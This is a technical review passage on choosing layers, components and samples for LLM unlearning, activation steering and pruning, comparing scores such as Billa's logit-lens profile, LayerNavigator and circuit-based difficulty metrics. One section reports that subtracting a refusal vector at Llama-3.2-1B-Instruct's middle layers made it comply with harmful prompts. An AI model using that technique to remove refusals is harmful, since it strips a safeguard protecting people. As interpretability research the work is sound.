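A simpler way to choose where to unlearn is to look at the gradients of two losses, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, do this for models that connect images and text, including CLIP, the image generator Stable Diffusion and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. For each layer they calculate two numbers:

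importance = length of the forget gradient / length of the layer's weights

alignment = cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients

A good layer has high importance and low alignment. Low alignment matters because a small step along the forget gradient changes the retain loss in proportion to the dot product of the forget and retain gradients. If the two gradients are at right angles, the retain loss hardly changes at first.

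The two criteria can conflict. Suppose layer A has an importance of 0.04 and an alignment of 0.10, layer B has 0.03 and 0.02, and layer C has 0.02 and 0.05. Layer C is ruled out because B is better on both criteria. A and B remain candidates because A has higher importance and B has lower alignment. Cai and colleagues look for the best compromise among such candidates. They calculate the gradient only once and choose the step size by testing several on a small validation set.

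One experiment made CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, forget what certain celebrities look like. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 73.1% to zero. It fell from 60.1% to 60.0% on general images and from 61.4% to 58.3% on a set of celebrity faces. Repeated gradient ascent, at its gentler setting, also reduced accuracy on the forgotten people to zero and did as well on general images, but accuracy on the celebrity faces fell further, to 53.9%.

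A single layer is evidently enough for this task, but that comparison does not show how much the choice of layer contributed, because the competing methods also differ in other ways. Importance and alignment are measured-importance scores, but unlike Activations and the causal scores, they include an estimate of the harm a change would do to everything else. MemFlex and WAGLE also use retain gradients, yet they did not beat random vectors in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so including the retain set in a score does not guarantee a better trade-off.

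### Layer rules in unlearning

None of the four language-model unlearning studies described here compared mechanistic localization with a layer-position rule. Three used random controls (Lee and colleagues, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and Das and Roy), and the fourth, by Boglioni and colleagues, compared complete methods. The evidence therefore addresses whether localization does better than random selection, but not whether a structural rule does better than localization. Editing studies have made that comparison, and a fixed layer often did as well as or better than a layer chosen by causal tracing.

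AlphaEdit comes closest to using a position rule. Boglioni and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 in both models, relying on earlier findings that favour early-to-middle layers instead of running causal tracing for this method. Because one model has 16 layers and the other 32, the edited layers fall roughly in the second quarter of the smaller model but proportionally much earlier in the larger one. AlphaEdit did poorly, but this is weak evidence against the rule, because the method also had trouble telling forgotten and retained questions apart when they shared a format, and the study did not test it at other layers.

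The experiments with planted knowledge could not fairly test a rule for choosing which layers to change. Lee and colleagues scattered the planted vectors at random over the whole network, and Boglioni and colleagues did the same with individual weights in all but the last two layers. Each eligible layer therefore held about the same share of the planted knowledge, so depth could not be used to locate it. Some layers might still have been safer to change than others.

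Knowledge acquired in ordinary training is probably less evenly spread. The fact-lookup blocks for athletes were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, all within about the first quarter of the network. A researcher could try the rule "update the MLP blocks in the first quarter, except for the first two layers" without training any probes. The random-MLP control does not test this rule, because it picks blocks from any depth. If the rule worked as well as the probes did, researchers could get the study's gains on a new model without repeating the analysis that led to the rule.

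Das and Roy's results suggest a different range, since the components they selected for biology in Qwen3-8B were between about 35% and 85% of the way through the network. A control would be a set of modules drawn at random from that range, with the same number of weights and the same intervention. If the random set performed as well as the localized set, depth would provide most of the useful information. If the localized set still performed better at small sizes, localization would have found something that depth does not capture. A rule based on depth would be harder to apply to Phi-4-mini, where the causal effects were spread over several moderate peaks that varied by subject.

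## Scores that choose the layer for steering

The unlearning studies never compared a score or a mechanism with a simple rule about layers. Steering makes that comparison easier because adding a vector leaves the weights unchanged. A researcher can try every layer in turn, then compare the layer a score recommends with the best layer and the one a simple rule would have picked. Billa's main experiments took about four hours on a single graphics card.

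### Building and applying the vector

A difference-of-means vector is the average activation with the wanted behaviour minus the average without it. The researcher computes it at one layer and, when the model runs on a new prompt, adds a multiple of it at the same layer:

steered activation = activation + α × steering vector

A small α may have no effect, and a large one can ruin the text. In one of Billa's experiments, completions turned into repetition at multipliers of 2 and above.

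*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) describes two ways of collecting the activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes a question with two possible answers, appends each answer separately and records the activation at the answer token. This gives a matched pair for every question, but activations at an answer token may differ from those in the prompt. The paper's method instead sorts prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour on its own, and records the activation at the last token of each prompt.

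Each layer has its own vector, and the usual rule is to use the one from the middle layer. The intuition is that early layers are still computing what the words mean, while little computation remains after late layers for the vector to influence. A looser version of the rule allows any layer in the middle third.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa's alternative to the middle-layer rule is the Linear Accessibility Profile, which has three numbers for each layer. The main one is the accuracy of the logit lens:

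A_lin = prompts whose top token at this layer is the right answer / all prompts

For arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =", A_lin in Gemma-2-2B is close to zero up to layer 20. It then rises to 0.264 at layer 21, 0.545 at layer 22 and 0.686 at layer 23, and falls to 0.573 at the last layer (layer 25, counting from zero).

The second number is the probe gap:

probe gap = A_mlp − A_lin

A_mlp is the accuracy when a small trained network corrects the activation before the same unembedding is applied. For geography prompts, A_mlp is 1.000 and A_lin is 0.280, a gap of 0.72. The third number, perturbation sensitivity, is how much the output scores change when the activation is shifted by 1% of its length in each of ten random directions.

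These numbers define three regimes. Where A_mlp is low, the model has not yet represented the concept, and no steering method should work. Where A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the information is present in a form that the output projection cannot extract, so a difference of means should fail, though an SAE feature might succeed. Where A_lin is high, a difference of means should work.

The argument for this is that the model's readout is approximately linear, so the output scores after steering are roughly the old scores plus the steering vector's projection through the unembedding. Suppose the model scores London 12 and Paris 9 on a prompt. If the vector adds 4 to Paris and subtracts 2 from London, Paris wins 13 to 10. If it adds 4 to an unrelated word and almost nothing to Paris, the answer stays London, however cleanly the vector separates the two cities inside the model.

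Two of Billa's comparisons support this. Trained classifiers distinguished target prompts from other prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so separation alone is a poor guide to where to steer. For sequence prompts ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), steering at the classifier's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer overall. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction to the logit lens and reads intermediate layers better, was less useful than the logit lens for choosing where to steer. It identified the best layer for geography, but steering at the layers it indicated for sequences and analogies achieved only 47% and 8% of the largest possible effect.

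The evidence for the middle regime is weaker. The trained network got every geography prompt right, although the model itself answers only 60.1% of them correctly. The network has about 2.4 million parameters and was trained on a few hundred prompts, so it may have supplied some answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Billa also puts all five prompt families in this regime at layer 15, with A_mlp above 0.7, but elsewhere gives peak A_mlp values of 0.647 and 0.629 for two of them. Whether SAE features work where a difference of means fails remains untested.

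### Which concepts respond

A concept's highest A_lin across all layers can also predict whether the concept will respond to steering at all. A layer rule cannot predict this because it gives the same result for every concept in the model.

Billa's first test found little correlation between peak A_lin and steering effect (0.18, p = 0.54) across five families of tasks, which were arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations (opposites, plurals and past tenses) and analogies. Because these families differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, Billa built 25 new ones with two answers each, such as Europe or Asia and metal or wood, using balanced groups and consistent templates. Across the 24 usable families, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. These higher correlations therefore apply to concepts posed as nearly identical tasks, and the correlation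 to expect when choosing between interventions on geography and arithmetic is closer to 0.18.

Part of the high correlation comes from concepts that never become readable and never respond to steering. On Gemma-2-2B, twelve families had a peak A_lin below 0.1, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.024 in these. Of the twelve families above 0.1, nine had effects larger than 0.03. The score is therefore a useful screen, but it is less good at ranking the concepts that pass. Among those, the correlation was 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B, although it was still at least 0.84 on the three Qwen and Llama models.

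The screen can fail, as it did for even and odd numbers. Their peak A_lin was 0.265, but steering towards "odd" had almost no effect. When Billa passed the steering vector through the unembedding, "odd" ranked below 13,000th in the vocabulary. The right answer could be decoded at that layer, but the average difference between the two groups did not point towards it.

The model's own accuracy might predict steerability as well as A_lin does, and it can be measured without looking inside the model. A_lin closely follows accuracy, reaching at least 0.47 on prompts that the model answers correctly and at most 0.17 on the others, but Billa does not test accuracy as a predictor of steerability. A_lin on Qwen-1.5B also had a correlation of 0.85 with steering effects on Llama-8B, which suggests that it partly measures how easy a concept is for language models in general.

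The length of the steering vector, a cruder measurement, was enough to predict side effects. Across 27 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, it had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the disturbance to unrelated prompts.

### Steering late without a score

Within a single family, Billa reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between a layer's A_lin and the effect of steering there. Depth is a strong rival explanation, because A_lin is zero in early layers and peaks in late ones, and the steering effect follows the same pattern. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Its last three columns show how much steering raises the target token's probability at the best layer, at the layer with the highest A_lin, and at the second-to-last layer.

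| Family | Rank correlation | Partial correlation, depth held constant | Best layer | Highest A_lin | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.814 | 0.869 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word transformations | 0.871 | 0.809 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Analogies | 0.866 | 0.647 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.719 | 0.688 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.758 | 0.372 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

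Holding depth constant lowers four of the five correlations and reduces the pooled correlation from 0.777 to 0.507. Squaring 0.507 gives about 0.26, so A_lin accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance that a straight line in depth leaves unexplained. Causal tracing accounted for about 9% in its best editing problem. A_lin does add information here, even if some of that quarter reflects the curved relationship with depth.

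Billa also shuffled the steering effects among each family's layers 10,000 times and never obtained a correlation as high as 0.777. Depth could still explain the correlation, because shuffling also removes the steering effects' trend with depth. A score that only rose from layer to layer would probably pass this test too.

Perturbation sensitivity correlated more strongly with the steering effect than A_lin did for arithmetic (−0.990 versus 0.719), sequences and analogies, even though it uses random directions and no information about where the concept is readable. In the arithmetic prompts, sensitivity fell steadily from layer 18 to layer 24 and then jumped at the last layer. A general measure of how close a layer is to the output may therefore predict much of what A_lin predicts.

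The last column of the table tests position most directly. Always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, achieved 100%, 99.6%, 100%, 92% and 79% of the best possible effect in the five families, or 97% when the effects are summed. The score does better only on arithmetic and geography. In a separate comparison, steering at the middle layer, the rule that Billa mainly argues against, raised the target's probability by between 0.000 and 0.006, so that rule is easy to beat on tasks where the model must produce one particular next token.

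Billa also had to exclude the final layer, where A_lin behaves oddly, when choosing the layer with the highest A_lin for the table. Without that exclusion, the chosen layer for geography would be the final one, where steering gave 0.1% of the best effect.

Billa tested the second-to-last layer only on Gemma-2-2B, and the vectors came from just three target prompts for analogies and four for word transformations. Still, a rule that chooses a late layer might carry over to other models. In the London-to-Paris experiments, choosing the layer by A_lin gave layer 22 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 13 in the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, both at a relative depth of just under 0.9. In four transformer models, A_lin stayed at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers and then rose sharply.

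### Why refusal responds in the middle

The middle-layer rule became popular through work on broader behaviour, where it has worked better. Billa built a refusal vector for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Subtracting the vector at layer 0 did not stop the model from refusing, but subtracting it at layer 13 made the model comply. Steering began to work at layer 8, the middle of the network.

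A likely reason is that a model can refuse in many different words, so the vector only has to shift an internal judgement about the request, which later layers can turn into a sentence. Changing London to Paris, however, requires a particular word, so the vector has no effect unless later layers translate it into that word.

This experiment gives little support to A_lin, because refusal has no single correct token for the logit lens to detect. Billa instead measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This measure correlated with the steering effect at 0.945 across the eight layers tested, and its value in the middle layer was 0.988. For factual prompts, separation by a trained classifier was almost useless for choosing a layer. Which measurement to trust therefore depends on the kind of behaviour being steered.

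The best depth also depends on which tokens receive the vector. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about pictures, by adding vectors at the image tokens. Across 50 random pairs of image classes, steering worked best in early to middle layers. To find out why, they set the activations at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions of the pictures, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference, because the text tokens had already taken up the information.

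### Separation, consistency and spread

For behavioural traits, most selectors start from how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, use the discriminability index d′. In its standard form it is

d′ = distance between the two means / standard deviation within each set

with everything measured along the steering vector. They report that d′ reliably identified the best layer for five multiple-choice behaviour datasets on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

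*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) scores each layer by adding two terms. The first, D, is the share of the variance along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the two sets. The second, consistency, is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each pair's difference vector. Both terms reuse activations already collected to build the steering vector, so they require almost no extra computation.

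D and d′ contain much the same information. For two sets of equal size and spread,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so a d′ of 2 gives a D of 0.5, and a larger d′ always gives a larger D. Applied to the same activations, the two measures rank layers identically. Tests of D are therefore informative about d′ as well, although researchers may scale the activations differently before computing them.

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test on six behaviours, including conscientiousness and self-awareness. For each, they built vectors from about 700 pairs of answers and used 100 held-out questions to measure the probability of the answer that fits the behaviour. Their position baseline was a layer drawn at random from the middle third. The table gives average probabilities (%) when each method chose one layer. The last column shows results for a version of their method, TopoSteer, that uses only the directions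 of the difference vectors.

| Model | Unsteered | Random middle-third layer | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

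D alone did worse than a random middle-third layer on three of the five models, which is hard to reconcile with the success of d′ on Gemma. LayerNavigator beat the random layer on all five models, but by at most 3.3 points, and by less than half a point on the three Qwen models. With one random draw and 100 questions per behaviour, differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. Consistency seems to help more than separation does, but picking a middle-third layer at random works nearly as well as LayerNavigator without measuring either.

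TopoSteer gives a layer a higher score when its difference vectors are more spread out, which is the opposite of D. It connects the endpoints of all the vectors with the shortest possible network of straight lines and uses the total length as the score. If the variation between examples doubles while the two means stay fixed, TopoSteer's score doubles, but a D of 0.5 falls to 0.2.

The directions-only version averaged 79.2% over the five models, compared with 77.7% for LayerNavigator. Nearly all of that lead comes from Qwen-3B. Without that model, the averages are 81.1% and 81.0%.

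TopoSteer's score may owe some of its success to layer depth. When each method chose three layers of Qwen-3B to steer for conscientiousness, LayerNavigator picked layers 21 to 23, and the probability of the fitting answer fell from 69.4% without steering to 51.6%. TopoSteer picked layers 33 to 35, and the probability rose to 84.9%. Those are the last three of the model's 36 layers, so a rule to steer the last three would have made the same choice. Depth may also contribute on Llama-8B, where the difference vectors for this trait are tightly bunched at layer 0 and spread out in later layers. Nguyen and colleagues' position baseline doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the middle third of the layers.

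Other methods use separation to exclude layers instead of ranking them. Vogels and colleagues use the steering vector as a classifier and steer only at layers where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.7. *Selective Steering* (2026) requires the two sets' average projections to have opposite signs. A layer with averages of +2 and −1 would qualify, but one with averages of +5 and +2 would not, although both pairs are 3 apart.

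Trial interventions again did better than scores computed without steering. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which steers labelled examples and learns from the results which layers to choose for each prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and TopoSteer 78.9%, but W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes to run all six behaviours, compared with 8.4 minutes for TopoSteer.

### Using a score to narrow a search

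A score can also save work by reducing the number of layers to try. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* treats steering as a search for the best combination of layer and strength, in which each trial means generating replies and having another language model grade them. For each layer, it computes alignment from 500 difference vectors (five pairs of contrasting instructions, each applied to 100 questions):

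alignment = average cosine similarity between all pairs of difference vectors

These vectors come from the last token of the prompt. The vector used for steering is instead an average over the reply, because that steers better.

The study covered 20 concepts on three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. An optimiser had 50 trials to choose a layer and one of nine steering strengths, using earlier results to decide what to try next. It took 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of its eventual best performance when every layer was available. It took 8.2 when restricted to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, a reduction of 39.8%. The final performance changed by 0.16 points on a 100-point scale.

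Those figures do not show how much of the reduction in trials depends on alignment, because the comparison was with a search over all layers. Restricting the search to any 15 layers makes it smaller, especially in a model with 80. The natural control would be a search over 15 neighbouring layers around the middle. If that also needed about eight trials, the alignment score would be unnecessary for this purpose.

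The restriction noticeably reduced performance for 8 of the 60 model-concept combinations, by 10.8 points in the worst case. Most of these failures occurred where alignment measured at the end of the prompt and alignment measured over the reply varied across layers in unrelated ways. A researcher can check for this before steering and allow more layers if it occurs.

Alignment ranks layers higher when their difference vectors point the same way, while TopoSteer's directions-only score ranks them higher when the vectors point in many directions. Both may work in their own settings, since one study graded whole replies and the other measured the probability of a one-word answer. But neither score seems likely to measure a general property of good steering layers.

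*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* also measures granularity, which is the average alignment within a single question divided by the average over all pairs. High granularity means that the direction is stable within a question but changes between questions. Concepts with high granularity tended to steer less well even at the best layer found, with a correlation of −0.46. For these concepts, a single averaged vector fits few of the inputs, and changing the layer does not solve that problem.

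### When the best layer moves

A fixed layer can only work well if the best layer is roughly the same across concepts and prompts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* found that different concepts responded best at different depths, and *Where to Steer* found that the best layer differed greatly between individual prompts for the same behaviour. The latter study steered each prompt in 13 multiple-choice behaviour datasets at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the wanted answer rose with strength.

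Choosing the best layer for each prompt with hindsight improved this slope by 55% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from that single layer in the 32-layer Llama model and 6.5 in the 40-layer Qwen model. For factual editing, however, Datta and colleagues found that a fixed layer usually came close to the layers chosen individually with hindsight.

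A trained predictor achieved only part of this gain. With ordinary CAA vectors, it raised the average slope by 19% on Llama (from 1.259 to 1.502) and by 12% on Qwen (from 1.493 to 1.675).

This predictor outperforms a structural rule without relying on any account of what the layers compute. It learns from trial interventions which kinds of prompt respond at which layers. Its only input is a numerical summary of the prompt's text from a separate OpenAI model, which worked better than summaries from the steered model's own first layer.

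Training history can also affect steering. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They steered each model with the average difference between its activations and those of the original model, and asked another language model to guess the quirk from the output. The steered text revealed substantially more about the quirk for some training methods than for others, even when the models had the same number of layers and the same width.

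Szablewski and colleagues report the best result from three layers, so their study does not show whether the best layer changed with the training method. Researchers could test this by steering the same models at every layer and recording where the effect peaks. If the peak moved with the training method, a layer chosen on one fine-tuned model would be unreliable even for another model fine-tuned from the same base.

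## Forecasts for individual features, components and samples

The fairest way to test finer measurements is to compare cases within one layer, because a rule about layers gives them all the same forecast. Several of the pruning and steering scores worked partly because they rose or fell with depth, and comparing within one layer removes that advantage.

Any remaining correlation may still not come from a mechanism, because components also differ in simple quantities such as the length of their output vectors, and samples differ in how well the model has learned them. A fair test has to include these quantities too, but Billa's comparison of concepts did not.

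Predictors also differ in when they become available. Some need only the unchanged model, some use results from earlier interventions, and others can be measured only after the new intervention has started.

### Steering single SAE features

Khan and colleagues define a feature's minimum effective coefficient, α*, as the smallest steering strength that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. Their main predictor, neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the 50 most similar directions in the same SAE. Calculating it requires only the SAE's weights.

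Steering one feature also pushes its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 4 along the first moves the activation by 2 along the second. When the neighbours also promote refusal, a smaller push should be enough, so density and α* should correlate negatively, as they did in all seven of these tests.

| Model and layer | Depth (%) | Correlation, responsive features | Correlation, all features |
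|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72 | −0.220 | −0.220 |

The third column leaves out features that never reached the threshold. Including them more than halves the correlation at layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model. A user would most want to avoid these features, so the last column, which includes them, is the better guide to practical value.

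Khan and colleagues conclude that the relationship does not hold near the output. It was no longer significant at layer 24, but the same nominal strengths applied about 2.5 times as much force there as at layer 22 and often produced garbled text. At layer 36 of the larger model, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold. Adjusting the strengths to each layer might give different results.

Transfer to other models was weak. On Llama, the correlation was −0.220, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in ranks. On Qwen3-8B, the correlation was positive (0.275) over all 113 features and close to zero among the 98 that responded. Khan and colleagues count the Qwen3-8B result as predicting whether a feature is steerable at all. But someone who had learned from Gemma to prefer crowded features would have picked more of the unresponsive ones on Qwen3-8B.

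Because only a few strengths were tested, α* has little variation for a regression to fit. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 responsive features had an α* of 2, 3 or 5. A regression of α* on density and two related measures had a cross-validated R² of at most 0.068 in any condition. The AUROC for separating features with an α* of 3 or less from those with a higher α* ranged from 0.61 to 0.82.

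In one comparison, which used a wider SAE on Gemma-2-2B, density predicted α* better than a trial intervention did. Density had a correlation of −0.435 with α*, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals after a push of strength 1. That push was a weak trial, however, because the median feature needed a strength of 3.

The forecasts also relied partly on intervention. Before ranking the features, Khan and colleagues activated each one artificially and discarded those that barely changed the model's output. This filter is useful because the inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features that make the model more likely to produce their associated words steer well, while features that merely activate on those words are relatively ineffective, even when they look relevant to the concept.

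Neighbour density takes little compute to measure from an SAE's weights, but it doesn't explain any algorithm in the model. Khan and colleagues found some support for their account of why it works. In one group of 73 features, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. This suggests that dense neighbours help only when they promote the desired behaviour. Since refusal was the only behaviour tested, density may not work for others.

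### Cutting the connections of a component

The strongest correlations within a layer come from an experiment that removes some of the signals passed between parts of a model. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) score each component (an attention head, an MLP block or the input embedding) by how strongly its output affects the attention and MLP blocks after it.

For an MLP block, the score multiplies the component's output by the block's first weight matrix and takes the length of the result:

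MLP score = length of (component output × input weights of the later MLP)

Attention needs a different formula. A head compares its current position with every earlier one and turns the resulting match scores into attention weights. Only differences between the match scores affect the weights, so adding 3 at one position moves attention towards it, but adding 3 at every position changes nothing. The attention score is therefore the standard deviation, across positions, of what the component adds to the match scores.

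Chen and colleagues sum these scores over all later blocks, using 1,000 sentences of ordinary text. The score depends on both the weights, which supply the connections, and the component outputs, which come from running the model.

To test it, they subtracted a component's output from the input of every later MLP block, leaving attention untouched, and measured how much perplexity rose. They then did the same for attention. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity in five Pythia models. The within-layer figures are averages of separate correlations for each layer, and the pooled figures combine all layers.

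| Model | MLP, within layer | MLP, pooled | Attention, within layer | Attention, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The score contains information that layer number does not. If depth were responsible for the correlations, they should be lower within layers than in the pooled data. For MLP connections, they were slightly higher within layers at every model size. For attention, they were lower within layers in the three smaller models and higher in the two larger ones.

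The figures probably overstate how well the score would rank a full set of components. Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer and chose them to span the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank. With only five, a ranking that swaps two neighbours but is otherwise perfect still has a correlation of 0.9 with the true order.

A more serious gap is that Chen and colleagues report no comparison with output length. Doubling a component's output doubles both of its scores, and removing a larger output will usually do more damage, so output length might predict damage nearly as well without any calculation of how later blocks process the output.

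The score also measures almost exactly what the intervention removes. Similarly, causal tracing best predicted editing outcomes when the edit closely resembled tracing. Still, deciding which heads to prune requires a ranking within a layer, which depth cannot provide.

Damage to a model's performance on a particular task is harder to forecast than damage to its performance on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues used the same decomposition to trace how GPT-2 small completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". The decomposition assigned high credit to attention heads in the first layer, but did so just as often on control prompts, in which no name was repeated. Heads that earlier interventions had linked to the task appeared much less often on the control prompts. A head's large contribution is therefore not enough to show that the task depends on it, and the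 comparison with control prompts was needed to separate the two kinds of head.

### Samples that resist unlearning

Some facts survive an unlearning procedure that erases others. In the experiments with planted personal data, different methods tended to leave the same people's details exposed, so part of the difficulty seems to depend on the sample. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) try to predict this difficulty from circuits in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*.

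They first find a circuit for each sample. For every connection between components, they estimate how much the model's output would change if the signal along that connection were different, and they keep the important connections. They then compare the sample's circuit with two reference circuits, or anchors. One comes from samples that were easy to unlearn and the other from samples that survived. With s_E and s_H as the similarities to the easy and hard anchors, the Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) is:

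CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

A circuit with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy anchor and 0.4 to the hard anchor has a CUD of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. A value near 0 predicts easy unlearning, and a value near 1 predicts difficult unlearning.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to select easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, the collection of questions about fictitious authors. They ran the same unlearning methods on these sets and on TOFU's default forget set. Unlearning efficacy is higher when the model's answers overlap less with those in the forget set.

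| Method | Default set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

The hard sets reduced efficacy by 14.1 points on average, and the easy sets raised it by 3.3. Performance on retained data was 2.4 points lower with the hard sets than with the default one. In a separate test on film recommendations, the hard sets caused a drop of about 20 points. The score can evidently be used to identify groups of samples on which several methods are less effective.

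The score from Cheng and colleagues can serve as a forecast for another sample without further unlearning, but only after several unlearning runs to build its anchors. To find the anchors, they ran unlearning with five random seeds and kept the samples whose loss stayed low or rose afterwards every time. They don't describe excluding these samples from the easy and hard sets used for testing, where the anchors could make the score look better than it is.

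The anchors seem to carry over between methods. Scores based on Gradient Difference correlated at 0.76 with scores based on UNDIAL. CUD might therefore save work for someone who has run one method and plans to try others. Building the anchors took about an hour for a tenth of TOFU.

Depth could explain much of the result, even though CUD has no rule based on layer. All ten of the connections that Cheng and colleagues list as most overrepresented in easy circuits end at layer 8 or earlier. Nine of the ten most overrepresented in hard circuits end at layer 10 or later, or go directly to the output. For example, the connection from the layer 2 MLP to the layer 6 MLP appeared in 46.6% of easy circuits and 22.6% of hard ones.

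Cheng and colleagues did not test two simple baselines, the number of connections in a sample's circuit and the average layer at which those connections end. Calculating the average layer would still require finding the circuit, but not the anchors or the unlearning runs behind them. If it separated easy from hard samples as well as their method does, knowing the particular connections would add little to the forecast.

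They also tested other explanations. CUD was unrelated to text length (correlation −0.02), and three measures of circuit similarity gave comparable results. A search for shared vocabulary found no common topic, but many of the most frequent phrases in both groups were authors' names, so some of the difficulty may be common to all questions about one author.

The results also give only one efficacy value before unlearning, 22.0. If the model's recall was already better on the hard samples, part of the gap would have existed before any method ran. Recall of each sample would be a predictor that takes much less compute to measure.

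*A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score closer to this idea, Memory Removal Difficulty, which measures how much the probability of a sample's text fluctuates under small changes to the model's weights. A sample whose probability hardly changes should be hard to forget. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between this kind of difficulty and CUD, so samples that were hard by one measure tended slightly to be easy by the other. They interpret this as evidence that the scores capture different things, but they did not test which one better predicts the outcome of unlearning.

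### When steering pushes the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on many individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. For roughly a third of the samples, steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, with the same layer and method.

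Directional agreement and d′, both measured on the activations used to build each vector, predicted steering outcomes. Directional agreement is the same quantity as LayerNavigator's consistency term, and d′ measures separation. Datasets with higher values had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that both measures predict steering success.

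These are true forecasts because they use only activations from the unsteered model. The same kinds of measurement gave mixed results when researchers used them to choose layers. They may work better for comparing behaviours at a single layer, where depth cannot change what the score means.

The size of the steering effect may partly reflect the length of the vector. If every individual difference has length 10, an average cosine similarity of 0.8 with the steering vector gives a vector of length 8, and a similarity of 0.4 gives one of length 4. Braun and colleagues mostly added the vector at its natural length, so datasets with better agreement tended to be steered more strongly. Length explains the wrong-way samples less easily, since a longer vector pointing in the wrong direction for a prompt should do more harm. The result on reliability is therefore more convincing than the result on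 effect size.

However, the predictors describe a dataset as a whole, so when agreement is low, a researcher can expect many prompts to move the wrong way but cannot tell which ones. Changing the format of the training prompts did not help much. Seven formats produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but all the vectors had a positive average effect and no format was clearly best.

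### Forecasting side effects

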